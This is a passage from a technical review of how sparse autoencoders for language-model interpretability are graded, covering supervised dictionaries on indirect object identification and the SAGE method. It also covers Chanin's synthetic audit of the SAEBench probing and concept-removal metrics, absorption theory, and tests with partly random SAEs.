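An SAE that found both the shared and the specific vector would be correct, but it could score poorly if graded by direction. If the shared vector is twice as long as the specific one and perpendicular to it, the specific vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with the supervised vector for "Mary", even though its latent would fire on exactly the right prompts. This is why Makelov and colleagues did not grade SAEs by their cosine similarity to the supervised dictionary.

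They defend their attributes partly by pointing out that the supervised dictionary passed their tests, while the one based on the order of the names did not. They also argue that people would want to control and understand properties such as the IO name, whatever units the model uses. Finally, the sufficiency, necessity and sparse control tests do not require latents to match the attributes.

The control test weakens the objection. In the gender example, replacing one name with another would take at most two removals and two additions. It is therefore hard to argue that an SAE that needs 32 changes has found a slightly different but equally good set of features. But the test only measures control over IO, S and Pos, so an SAE that allowed precise edits to some other property would get no credit.

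Makelov and colleagues accept that several descriptions could fit the model equally well. One alternative they tried combined each name with its position, as in "Mary is the IO and comes first". It produced almost the same reconstructions as the original attributes, and its vectors were close to sums of the original vectors. This makes the original attributes more credible, but it does not rule out a very different description, because these two are closely related.

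### SAGE and larger models

The method is hard to apply to other tasks because it depends on a known circuit and a separate SAE for every location in that circuit. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tried to remove both requirements.

To find the locations automatically, they take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. For each connection between two attention heads, they estimate how the logit difference would change if the first head sent the second its output from the other prompt:

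estimated effect = (e′ − e) · (g + g′)/2

Here e and e′ are the first head's outputs on the two prompts, and g and g′ are the gradients, which measure how sensitive the logit difference is to those outputs. Computing this estimate takes far less computation than trying every replacement. The researchers average the estimates over 250 pairs and check the strongest connections by intervening on them. They then build a least-squares dictionary at the locations they found and scale its vectors to fit each activation.

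To avoid training new SAEs, they use public ones trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every head and MLP layer adds its output. They run the SAE on this total and keep the active latents that align best with the output of the head they want to study. They then choose new values for these latents to bring their sum as close as possible to the head's output.

This makes large public SAEs testable, but it no longer tests the complete SAE. It uses the SAE's decoder directions and its choice of active latents, but not its values for those latents. An SAE with good directions and inaccurate values could therefore score higher than it would with its own values.

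On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. An SAE with about 128,000 latents did better than one with 32,000, but neither came close to the supervised dictionary. For the S name and the order of the names, even 16 SAE edits had little effect. Each edit swaps one latent for another, so 16 edits can change up to 32 latents.

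The supervised dictionary was tested on an easier task than in the original study. Venhoff and colleagues used only ten names and two training templates with fixed places and objects, so there are 360 possible prompts. The dictionary needs 22 vectors for these prompts, compared with 434 for the 216 names that Makelov and colleagues used. Its higher scores therefore do not show that automatic search found better locations.

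Venhoff and colleagues also tested supervised dictionaries on a task with no previously mapped circuit. Each prompt contains a sequence of tokens followed by a pattern of two names, then repeats the sequence and the start of the pattern. The model has to supply the next name. At least 80% of the dictionaries' edits succeeded in each of the three models tested, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

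The SAEs again did worse, though those for Gemma-2-2B gave some control over the model's answers. In one group of locations, the model gave the intended answer in 40 to 50% of cases after 16 edits, up from none before editing. Two edits produced the intended answer in 25% of cases with a 65,000-latent SAE and about 5% with a 16,000-latent one.

These results suggest that the gap between supervised dictionaries and SAEs is not specific to one circuit or model. But SAGE automates only the search for locations, so someone still has to write the prompts and decide which attributes matter, and both tasks depend on names and their order.

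### Grading SAEs on roles and words

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses simpler sentences and newer models. Every sentence has the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations and five verbs. The answer key pairs each word with its grammatical role, such as "subject is actor" or "object is chef", which gives 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 properties.

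They studied three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, using the activation at the full stop, and three models that turn sentences into vectors for search. For each model, they compared three kinds of SAE. The first was an ordinary TopK SAE. The second had 159 latents and an extra loss that trained each latent to detect one property. They calculated the third from a formula in which the model combines one vector for the word with another for its role, similar to the one Lee and colleagues used for squares and states in Othello.

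They graded each latent by its quality, defined as the probability that it is more active on a random sentence with its property than on a random sentence without it. Ties count as half, so chance is 50%. For the TopK SAEs, they assigned each latent the property that suited it best on the training sentences and graded it on new ones. The table gives the range across models:

| | Search models | Language models |
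|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 72.5–92.6% | 94.0–97.9% |
| SAE trained with labels | 97.3–99.99% | 99.4–99.9% |
| SAE calculated from the formula | 99.5–99.98% | 94.9–99.9% |

The TopK SAE for ModernBERT, one of the search models, had the lowest score. It explained slightly more variance than the SAE trained with labels (98.0% versus 96.8%), but its latents were much worse detectors.

The TopK scores are higher for language models partly because of how Zhang and McCoy chose the SAEs. For the language models, they trained many SAEs with different settings and kept those with the best quality on a separate set of sentences, whereas for the search models they chose by sparsity and reconstruction. Labels were therefore used to select the language-model SAEs, though not to train them, and this selection method can't be used for features without labels.

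A latent with a quality of 94% can also be a poor detector, because each occupation is the subject of only one sentence in 77. For example, a latent that fires with the same strength on every sentence about an actor and on 12% of the others has a quality of 94%. But only about a tenth of the sentences on which it fires are about an actor, so its F1 score is 0.18.

The score also averages over latents instead of properties, so it does not measure how many of the properties an SAE captures. The TopK SAEs had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents for 159 properties, and an SAE could score high with thousands of good latents for a few common words. On the other hand, a latent that never fires scores 50%, so ModernBERT's 72.5% could come from a dictionary in which 45% of the latents are perfect and the rest are dead.

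Zhang and McCoy tested whether the language models use the properties. They gave a model a sentence about an actor and a student, followed by "the student will be seen by the", and changed its answer by inserting activations from a sentence about a linguist. Using their formula to calculate the difference between the two sentences' activations had almost the same effect on the answer. This supports using the role-and-word pairs as an answer key, but they did not test whether editing the TopK latents could also change the answer.

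## Testing language-model benchmarks on planted features

Researchers rank language-model SAEs by proxy metrics, which they hope correlate with true quality. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected eight such metrics into one suite and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight. The suite has since become the standard way to argue that a new SAE design is an improvement.

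In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin used planted features to check whether three of these tests rank SAEs by their true quality, and also examined how the tests behave on Gemma-2-2B.

### Sparse probing, TPP and SCR

Sparse probing measures whether a few latents are enough to recognise a labelled concept, such as a text being in French. Researchers run the SAE on texts with and without the concept and average each latent's values over each text. They pick the k latents whose averages differ most between the two groups, train a linear probe on those latents alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent detects the concept well. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, covering languages, professions, product reviews, programming languages and news topics.

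The other two tests come from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), and both involve switching latents off.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether researchers can remove one concept without damaging related ones. They take short biographies of people in several professions and train one linear probe per profession. To target accountants, they give each latent a score:

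contribution = (decoder direction · probe direction) × (average value on accountants − average value on others)

They set the N latents with the highest contributions to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses. Then:

TPP = average loss for the targeted probe − average loss for the other probes

If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for accountants and by 3 points on average for the other professions, the score is 0.17. If the latents mix professions, accuracy falls by similar amounts for all the professions and the score is close to zero.

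Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. Researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. They then set to zero the N latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, and test the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

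Suppose the biased classifier has 70% accuracy and an unbiased one has 95%. If removing the latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 80%, SCR is 0.4. If removing them lowers its accuracy, SCR is negative.

### Building synthetic versions

Chanin used the standard version of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator and followed their recipe to train 35 SAEs, one at each of seven L0 values for each of the same five designs. Chanin measured the SAEs' true quality by MCC and F1.

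Chanin added four controls. Three were damaged versions of a JumpReLU SAE. One had random weights, one had random weights with a threshold that kept L0 near 25, and one had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The fourth was a perfect oracle. Its decoder directions were those of the 4,096 most frequent planted features, and its latents always took the true feature values. Its MCC and F1 were therefore both 1, and a sound proxy should give it the top score.

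The synthetic tasks imitate those in SAEBench:

- Sparse probing has 92 tasks. Some are about one feature, such as whether feature 1,347 is active. Others combine two or three features with "and" or "or", because a human concept may not match a single feature. "The letter L", for example, might be "capital L or lowercase l" to a language model.
- TPP has 60 groups of four sibling features. Only one sibling can be active at a time, just as each biography has one profession.
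- SCR has 9 to 12 pairs of features, depending on the random seed. The two features in a pair come from different trees, so they can occur together or separately, like gender and profession.

Half of the TPP groups and some of the probing tasks use only features outside the 4,096 most frequent. The SAEs should have few or no latents for these features, so the tasks serve as a negative control, and scores on them should not track an SAE's quality. SCR has no such control because these features occur together too rarely.

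Chanin compared the proxy's order with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. By a rough estimate, unrelated orders of 35 SAEs would usually give a value between −0.33 and 0.33.

### Sparse probing follows MCC but saturates

For the 35 trained SAEs, the correlations were:

| Features in the task | MCC, k = 1 | MCC, k = 4 | MCC, k = 16 | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 4 | F1, k = 16 |
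|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the dictionary | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Several, all in the dictionary | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Several, some outside | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| One, outside | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Several, all outside | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

At k = 16, which Chanin treats as the usual setting, the correlation with MCC was 0.49 for single features in the dictionary and 0.87 for combinations. For features outside the dictionary, the correlation was weak or negative, as it should be.

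Surprisingly, sparse probing agrees better with MCC, which grades decoder directions, than with F1, which grades firing, even though the probe never uses the decoder. Chanin's explanation is that the probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that also fires weakly on the wrong inputs does little harm. F1 counts these firings as errors, so in most of the designs it fell as L0 rose, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. These trends could also inflate the agreement with MCC, since any score that improves with L0 would tend to agree with MCC and disagree with F1. Correlations among SAEs with the same L0 would show how much of the agreement remains once L0 is held fixed.

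Sparse probing accuracy also saturates. On single features in the dictionary, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 at k = 16, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Ranking them by accuracy therefore depends on differences of less than one percentage point, which may be why the correlation was lower at k = 16 than at k = 4. Combinations of features are harder to detect, so accuracy on them can vary more. Accuracy is also lower on language models, at 0.72 with one latent and 0.85 with five for a public Gemma-2-2B SAE. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse probing scores in SAEBench fell within a narrow range and barely distinguished the SAE designs.

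Sparse probing does not use the decoder, so it cannot detect a broken one. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of another Gemma-2-2B SAE, its sparse probing score fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, although the intact SAE's TPP score was quite noisy. Sparse probing can therefore indicate good directions only to the extent that training improves the encoder and decoder together.

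### TPP and SCR can prefer worse SAEs

The results for the two removal tests were much less encouraging:

| | MCC, N = 10 | MCC, N = 100 | MCC, N = 500 | F1, N = 10 | F1, N = 100 | F1, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, in the dictionary | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.49 |
| TPP, outside | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| SCR, in the dictionary | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 | 0.41 | −0.34 | −0.42 |

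Chanin treats N = 10 as the usual setting for both tests, but the main results in SAEBench use N = 20. At N = 10, TPP was unrelated to MCC, and SAEs that detected the planted features better tended to score worse. TPP also agreed more with MCC on features outside the dictionary than on those inside it, whereas a valid test should do the reverse. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some kind of mixing between features with and without latents.

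L0 may partly explain TPP's negative correlation with F1. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that TPP favoured SAEs with an L0 above 400, well beyond the usual range. If it also favours a high L0 on synthetic data, it would favour the SAEs with the lowest F1.

SCR did reasonably well at N = 10, where its correlation with MCC was 0.65, but the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At larger values of N, better SAEs tended to score worse, with correlations of −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500.

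The result for N = 500 matters less in practice, because Karvonen and colleagues had already judged 500 latents too many for a person to analyse and found that comparisons between designs became unreliable at that setting. But they had considered N = 50 acceptable.

Both problems may arise because N is the same for every SAE. The oracle needs only one latent per feature, so removing ten latents also removes other features, some of which the classifier may need. With N = 500, the test removes 12% of the dictionary. This might delete the target feature completely from a good SAE, whereas a poor SAE might spread the target over many latents, some of which would survive.

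SCR also depends on how researchers train the biased classifier. When Chanin raised the batch size from 16 to 64, SCR's correlation with MCC fell from 0.79 to 0.54 in a test that included the controls. Karvonen and colleagues had a related problem while developing SCR. With large batches, their classifier for Gemma-2-2B learned very little about gender, so the test had an unsuitable mixture of the two signals.

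### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also looked for problems on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown, by testing four SAEs (two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka) at 28 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved steadily. At N = 50 and above, TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs. At N = 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs.

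When Karvonen and colleagues introduced the tests, they found that scores rose on average during training. But they trained for only 200 million tokens, and SCR reached about 85% of its final value in the first 20 million. Chanin's trends omit the first 100 million tokens, so the scores could have risen quickly at first and then declined.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another score that fell with more training. In one configuration, SCR at N = 20 was 0.229 for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and −0.061 for one trained on 500 million. However, the second SAE also had more feature absorption. Longer training may have made its latents worse at separating concepts, in which case the lower SCR was accurate. A decline during training is therefore a reason to suspect a metric, but it does not prove that the metric is wrong.

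The synthetic results help settle this for SCR. At N = 50 and above, SCR scores fell during training on Gemma-2-2B and were also lower for SAEs with higher known MCC. TPP failed the two checks at different settings. At N = 10, it rose during training but was unrelated to MCC on planted features. At N = 500, it fell during training but correlated positively with MCC.

TPP is also very noisy when N is small. Chanin tested one public Gemma-2-2B SAE five times with different random seeds, and its TPP score at N = 10 averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be meaningful, which is more than the average score. On sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 in accuracy is enough.

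Chanin recommends sae-probes and advises researchers to stop using the two removal tests, TPP and SCR. Dropping them would also weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which led on five tests in SAEBench: TPP, SCR, sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL, a test of editing facts. Some researchers still use both removal tests. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) mainly use sparse probing to measure whether information is concentrated in a few latents, with TPP and SCR as supporting evidence.

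### What the synthetic check cannot settle

Two other tests in the audit have no synthetic version. In automatic interpretation, one language model describes what makes a latent fire, and another uses the description to predict whether it will fire on new text, but planted features have no text to describe. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris, which requires a model that can answer questions. When Chanin repeated both tests on the same SAE, the scores were fairly consistent except on some parts of RAVEL, but a test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing.

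The verdicts also depend on the synthetic model. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the generator, with five trained SAEs for each. The correlations with MCC were:

| Synthetic model | Trained SAEs | Sparse probing, one feature, k = 16 | SCR, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Feature sizes vary more | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features half as frequent | 5 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
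| Features 1.5 times as frequent | 5 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Chanin considers the swing in SCR's rank correlation from 0.90 to −0.10 too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But with only five SAEs, swapping two neighbours in a perfect order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, and correlations between unrelated orders have a standard deviation of 0.5. The value of −0.10 is therefore weak evidence that SCR fails on that variant.

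Sparse probing's correlation varied just as much. Chanin attributes the 0.00 correlation to MCC not rising or falling steadily with L0 on that variant, and does not count it as a failure of the metric. But researchers use a proxy to find the best SAE, and here the proxy's ranking of the SAEs was unrelated to the true one.

TPP correlated more strongly with MCC on the variants. With the controls included, the correlation at N = 10 was between 0.65 and 0.77 on the variants, compared with 0.18 on the standard model. But the controls make up four of the nine SAEs in each variant and only four of the 39 in the standard test, so obvious differences between good and broken SAEs have more effect on the variants' correlations. Still, the near-zero result for TPP may partly reflect the standard model's settings.

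In the negative control, which uses single features outside the dictionary, the correlation between sparse probing and MCC rose from 0.23 on the standard model to 0.73 when features were more frequent. Chanin attributes this to probes detecting the outside features through correlated latents once those features fire often enough. Sparse probing may therefore have passed this control on the standard model partly because the outside features were rare.

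## How far the grades carry over to models with unknown features

In the SAEBench audit, the verdict on a metric sometimes depended on the generator's settings. Grades for SAEs have the same weakness, because each grade describes performance on one kind of artificial data, one game or one type of sentence. Some researchers argue that a method that fails on planted features will also fail on real ones. Another argument is that if SAEs behave much the same on a generator's data as they do on language models, the generator must be realistic.

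### The lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails when its own assumptions hold has "little hope" on a language model. This follows only if real activations are at least as hard to decompose as the synthetic ones in every way that affects the method.

The planted features probably overlap more than a large model's features do, which would make them harder to recover in that respect. For N random directions in D dimensions, the average overlap between nearest neighbours is roughly √(2 ln N / D). (The published formula leaves out the 2, but the published values fit the version with it.) This overlap is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, but it would be less than 0.1 for ten trillion random features in a model with more than 6,000 activation dimensions.

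However, interference also depends on how many features are active at once. If all active features have about the same size, the others disturb the reading of any one feature by roughly √(L0/D) times that size. This is 0.21 for SynthSAEBench, which has 34 active features in 768 dimensions. If Gemma-2-2B has about 200 active features in its 2,304 dimensions, as the indirect tests of L0 hinted, the figure would be 0.29, so by this estimate the language model is harder.

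Planted features with random directions could also be harder or easier to recover than the features of a trained language model. Training penalises interference between features that often occur together, so it may push their directions apart, while a random generator does not. But related features in a language model may also have similar directions, which would make them harder to separate.

An experiment by Nelson and colleagues shows how much such details matter. They planted 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time, and used either random or clustered directions. They also used real activations from Pythia-160M, another small language model. For each data set, they trained the same SAE several times from different starting points, matched the latents of each pair of runs one to one, and averaged the cosines:

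| | Random planted directions | Clustered planted directions | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.804 | 0.873 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.932 | 0.797 |

These scores measure agreement between runs, not closeness to the true features. TopK did worst on the planted data but much better on the language model. This is probably because the planted features could be negative, while a TopK latent cannot. TopK therefore needed two latents per feature and had only one. Anyone who applied the lower-bound argument here would have been too pessimistic about TopK.

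A failure on planted features is better evidence about other models when researchers know its cause. Absorption, for instance, occurs because merging a child feature with its parent lowers the loss, and this holds in any model where one feature fires only alongside another. A low overall score with no known cause gives much less reason to expect the same result in other models.

Passing a synthetic test is weaker evidence than failing one, because real activations may contain difficulties that the synthetic data lacks. AbsTopK allows negative latents, and iSAE-ME adds a penalty on overlapping latents and an encoder that refines its output in five steps. On synthetic data with random planted directions, iSAE-ME reconstructed the data almost perfectly and its runs were nearly identical. On Pythia-160M, it still reconstructed activations better than TopK and AbsTopK, but its runs agreed with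 each other less than TopK's did. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training has trouble finding the best solution on real activations.

### Reproducing patterns that researchers already knew

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point to five patterns that researchers had already seen in language models and that appear on SynthSAEBench:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction.
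- Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor latents.
- SAE latents detect features less well than supervised probes do.
- Raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

The benchmark's paper concludes that performance on the benchmark transfers to language models. Two patterns are weak evidence for this, because an unrealistic generator would probably produce them too. The first is that recall rises and precision falls as L0 increases, which tends to happen on almost any data because a higher L0 turns on more latents. The second is the advantage of probes, which learn from the same kind of labels that researchers use to grade them.

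The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are more informative, because one would not guess them from reconstruction alone. They also held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed most of the generator's settings, so they don't depend on carefully chosen values. But because they appear under nearly all settings, they can't be used to determine which settings resemble a language model.

The evidence for the Matryoshka pattern is also weaker than it looks. The evidence from language models comes partly from the TPP and SCR tests, which are unreliable, and Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same generator.

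A better test of a synthetic model is to derive a new prediction from it and check that prediction on a language model. Two studies from 2026 tried this.

### A predicted boundary for absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of concepts such as fruit, with children such as apple, banana and pear. In their synthetic model, each child's direction is the sum of a shared parent direction of length one and a part of its own, of length α. All these parts are perpendicular to one another. If k children are active, an SAE could use one latent per child or a single latent for the parent. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the costs are:

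one latent per child: λk

parent latent only: α²k + λ

The first option reconstructs the activation exactly. The second uses only one latent but loses the children's own parts. The costs are equal when:

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

For example, if α² is 0.5 and two children are active, both options have a loss of 2 at λ = 1. Above that penalty, the parent latent alone has the lower loss. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption, but state that their theorem does not predict the effect described earlier, in which a parent's latent stops firing when a child is active.

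The formula matched the synthetic results to within 15% for all 30 tested combinations of family size and α². This match is limited evidence for the formula, because the check computed the same two losses as the formula on each sample and recorded where the parent latent's loss became lower. It mainly tested whether one typical value of k can represent many. In a harder test on trained TopK SAEs, the predicted switch was close to the observed one in 12 of 16 cases.

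For language models, Zhang and colleagues preregistered the prediction that families with a higher boundary would show less absorption. They measured absorption by how often members of a family activated the same latent most strongly, and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between boundary and absorption. On 50 families in Pythia-160M, the correlation was +0.41, so the prediction failed. They traced the positive value to family size, but correcting for this left a correlation near zero.

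They then developed a different measure, the gap between how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and how well they match the children. They chose its details using one set of families, then tested it unchanged on new ones. With family size held constant, the correlations on the new families were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Groups of unrelated words did not produce correlations this strong.

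The test on new families makes it unlikely that the correlation arose by chance, but it only weakly supports the boundary. With family size held constant, the estimated boundary depends only on α², which measures how much the children differ from one another. The more they differ, the worse any single direction describes the whole family, and this could produce the correlation even if there were no boundary. The test also examined only the order of the families, not whether absorption begins at the predicted point.

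### Predictions from a theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features can be read back from the activation. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this list is essentially the only efficient one. Any shorter list that also describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

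They also prove that an SAE with too few latents still learns some of the true features. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary with m latents recovers every feature for which:

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

C is a constant that does not depend on m. The theorem requires the SAE's sparsity to match K, and its guarantee can be weak. On SynthSAEBench, about nine of the features active on each input are outside the 4,096 most common, so T is about 9, while the most common feature has a p of only 0.4. The theorem would guarantee nothing there unless C were below about 0.05. Peng and colleagues found in simulations that SAEs recover many more features than the theorem guarantees.

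The theory led to three predictions:

- Many latents in a small SAE should have counterparts in every larger one.
- SAEs trained on different data should share many latents.
- A large enough SAE should recover both parent and child features, even if a medium-sized one loses the parent.

Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for the greatest variation in the data.

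These results count against the view that SAE latents simply break into finer pieces as the dictionary grows. But a match required a cosine of only 0.7. In the golden retriever example, the merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each true direction. A clean latent in one SAE could therefore match a merged one in another, so a match does not show that either SAE found a true feature.

The third prediction is the most surprising, and Peng and colleagues found an example of it. They looked for the latent that best detected words starting with "a" and measured how often it fired for four two-letter beginnings:

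| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The medium-sized SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", which also contained part of the "a" direction. The general latent reappeared in the largest SAE. The two smaller SAEs could use only 32 latents at a time, while the largest could use 128. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the general latent no longer disappeared. It therefore seems to have disappeared because L0 was too low, not because the dictionary was medium-sized.

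This agrees with the small tests with planted features, in which too low an L0 caused latents to mix features. It is some of the better evidence that a result from planted data carries over to real models. So far the evidence comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models next.

### Partly random SAEs on language models

One could also try to check synthetic grades against the scores that SAEs get on language models. For this to work, those scores must distinguish SAEs that have learned features from SAEs that have not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by training SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values:

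- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay random, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

Their headline comparison is between 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs on automatic interpretation, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL, the fact-editing test. These figures come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the probing and editing scores belong to different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK at that layer show that no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything:

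| | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing, so the benchmarks can detect some benefit from training. But the differences are often small, and a new SAE design could easily score a few hundredths higher without learning better features.

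The soft-frozen SAE can also learn a lot about the true features, although it almost certainly can't match them closely. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. By chance, the best of the SAE's 73,728 latents would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and with a minimum cosine of 0.95 the editing score was still 0.681.

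On Llama-3-8B, the editing test could barely separate good SAEs from bad ones. Its score averages two measures, whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored only 0.53, while a baseline that explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on sparse probing scored 0.485.

Tests with known features have separated trained from random more clearly. SAEs reconstructed almost none of the chess board from an untrained GPT, though there the network was random rather than the SAE. The indirect object identification task is a closer comparison because Makelov and colleagues also froze the SAE's decoder at random directions. SAEs with frozen decoders gave much less control over the model's answers than fully trained ones.

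Differences between the tests may explain this. Makelov and colleagues allowed only a few latents to change and chose them without using their meaning. RAVEL uses labels to train a mask that selects which latents to swap, so it can build a working edit from many imperfect latents. Sparse probing picks the best of tens of thousands of latents, some of which will fit a concept by chance.

Scores that compare directions would be stricter still. A soft-frozen SAE could hardly pass the 0.8 cut-off that Korznikov and colleagues used for planted features, even though it did as well as the trained SAE on editing. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't show that two SAEs are equally close to the true features, or that the trained SAE has failed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs.

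### Differences between known and unknown features

The right settings for the generator are unknown, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may also have properties nobody has thought to model. They suggest building generators on different assumptions and comparing how SAEs train on each with how they train on language models. If only one generator reproduced the real training behaviour, that would be evidence for its assumptions, but several might fit equally well.

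A more basic problem is that some features may not be single directions. Suppose a model stores the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. An SAE could have seven latents, one pointing at each day, or four latents pointing up, down, left and right, with one or two active for each day. Both SAEs reconstruct every day perfectly, but the first uses fewer active latents while the second has a smaller dictionary.

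The feature is the circle, so neither set of directions is the true one. MCC would be higher for whichever set the researcher had chosen as the ground truth. A fairer score would compare the plane containing the circle with the plane the latents span, but it would not show whether the individual latents are useful.

Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes can arise from ordinary features. If neighbouring features tend to be active together, their sums can trace a curve even when their directions are unrelated. The researchers found small sets of latents that reproduced such shapes for dates and colours. This shows that curved shapes are compatible with their theory, but it doesn't show that the model uses those latents as its basic units, because an SAE can approximate almost any smooth curve with enough short straight pieces.

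Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply differently, pointing out that SAEs also fail when every feature is a single direction, so curved features can't be the only problem. This is a good reason to improve SAEs on linear data first, but it doesn't show how much of their failure on language models has the same cause.

Real networks with answer keys avoid some of these problems, but they cover only narrow tasks. A chess model has to represent little besides chess, while a language model needs features for every subject it writes about. The indirect object identification task uses a real language model, but its answer key has only three attributes. An SAE trained on web text might represent these attributes poorly because it uses its latents for more common patterns. That is still a failure for someone who wants to control names in a sentence, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

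The keys also contain only properties that people thought of. Researchers mainly want unsupervised methods to find features they have not thought of, and these may be harder to find. People are more likely to list common and simple properties. On data with planted features that fired at unequal rates, SAEs recovered common features far more often than rare ones. Grades on familiar concepts may therefore overstate how well a method finds unfamiliar ones.

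### Agreement between training runs

When a model's true features are unknown, researchers can train the same SAE more than once and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum". If the network has one correct set of features and two runs give different sets, at least one run must be wrong.

Agreement between two runs can put an upper limit on their accuracy. If two matched latents have a cosine of c with each other, their average cosine with any one true direction is at most √((1 + c)/2). The TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average c of 0.813. If the matched latents correspond to the same true features, their average cosine with the true directions is at most about 0.95.

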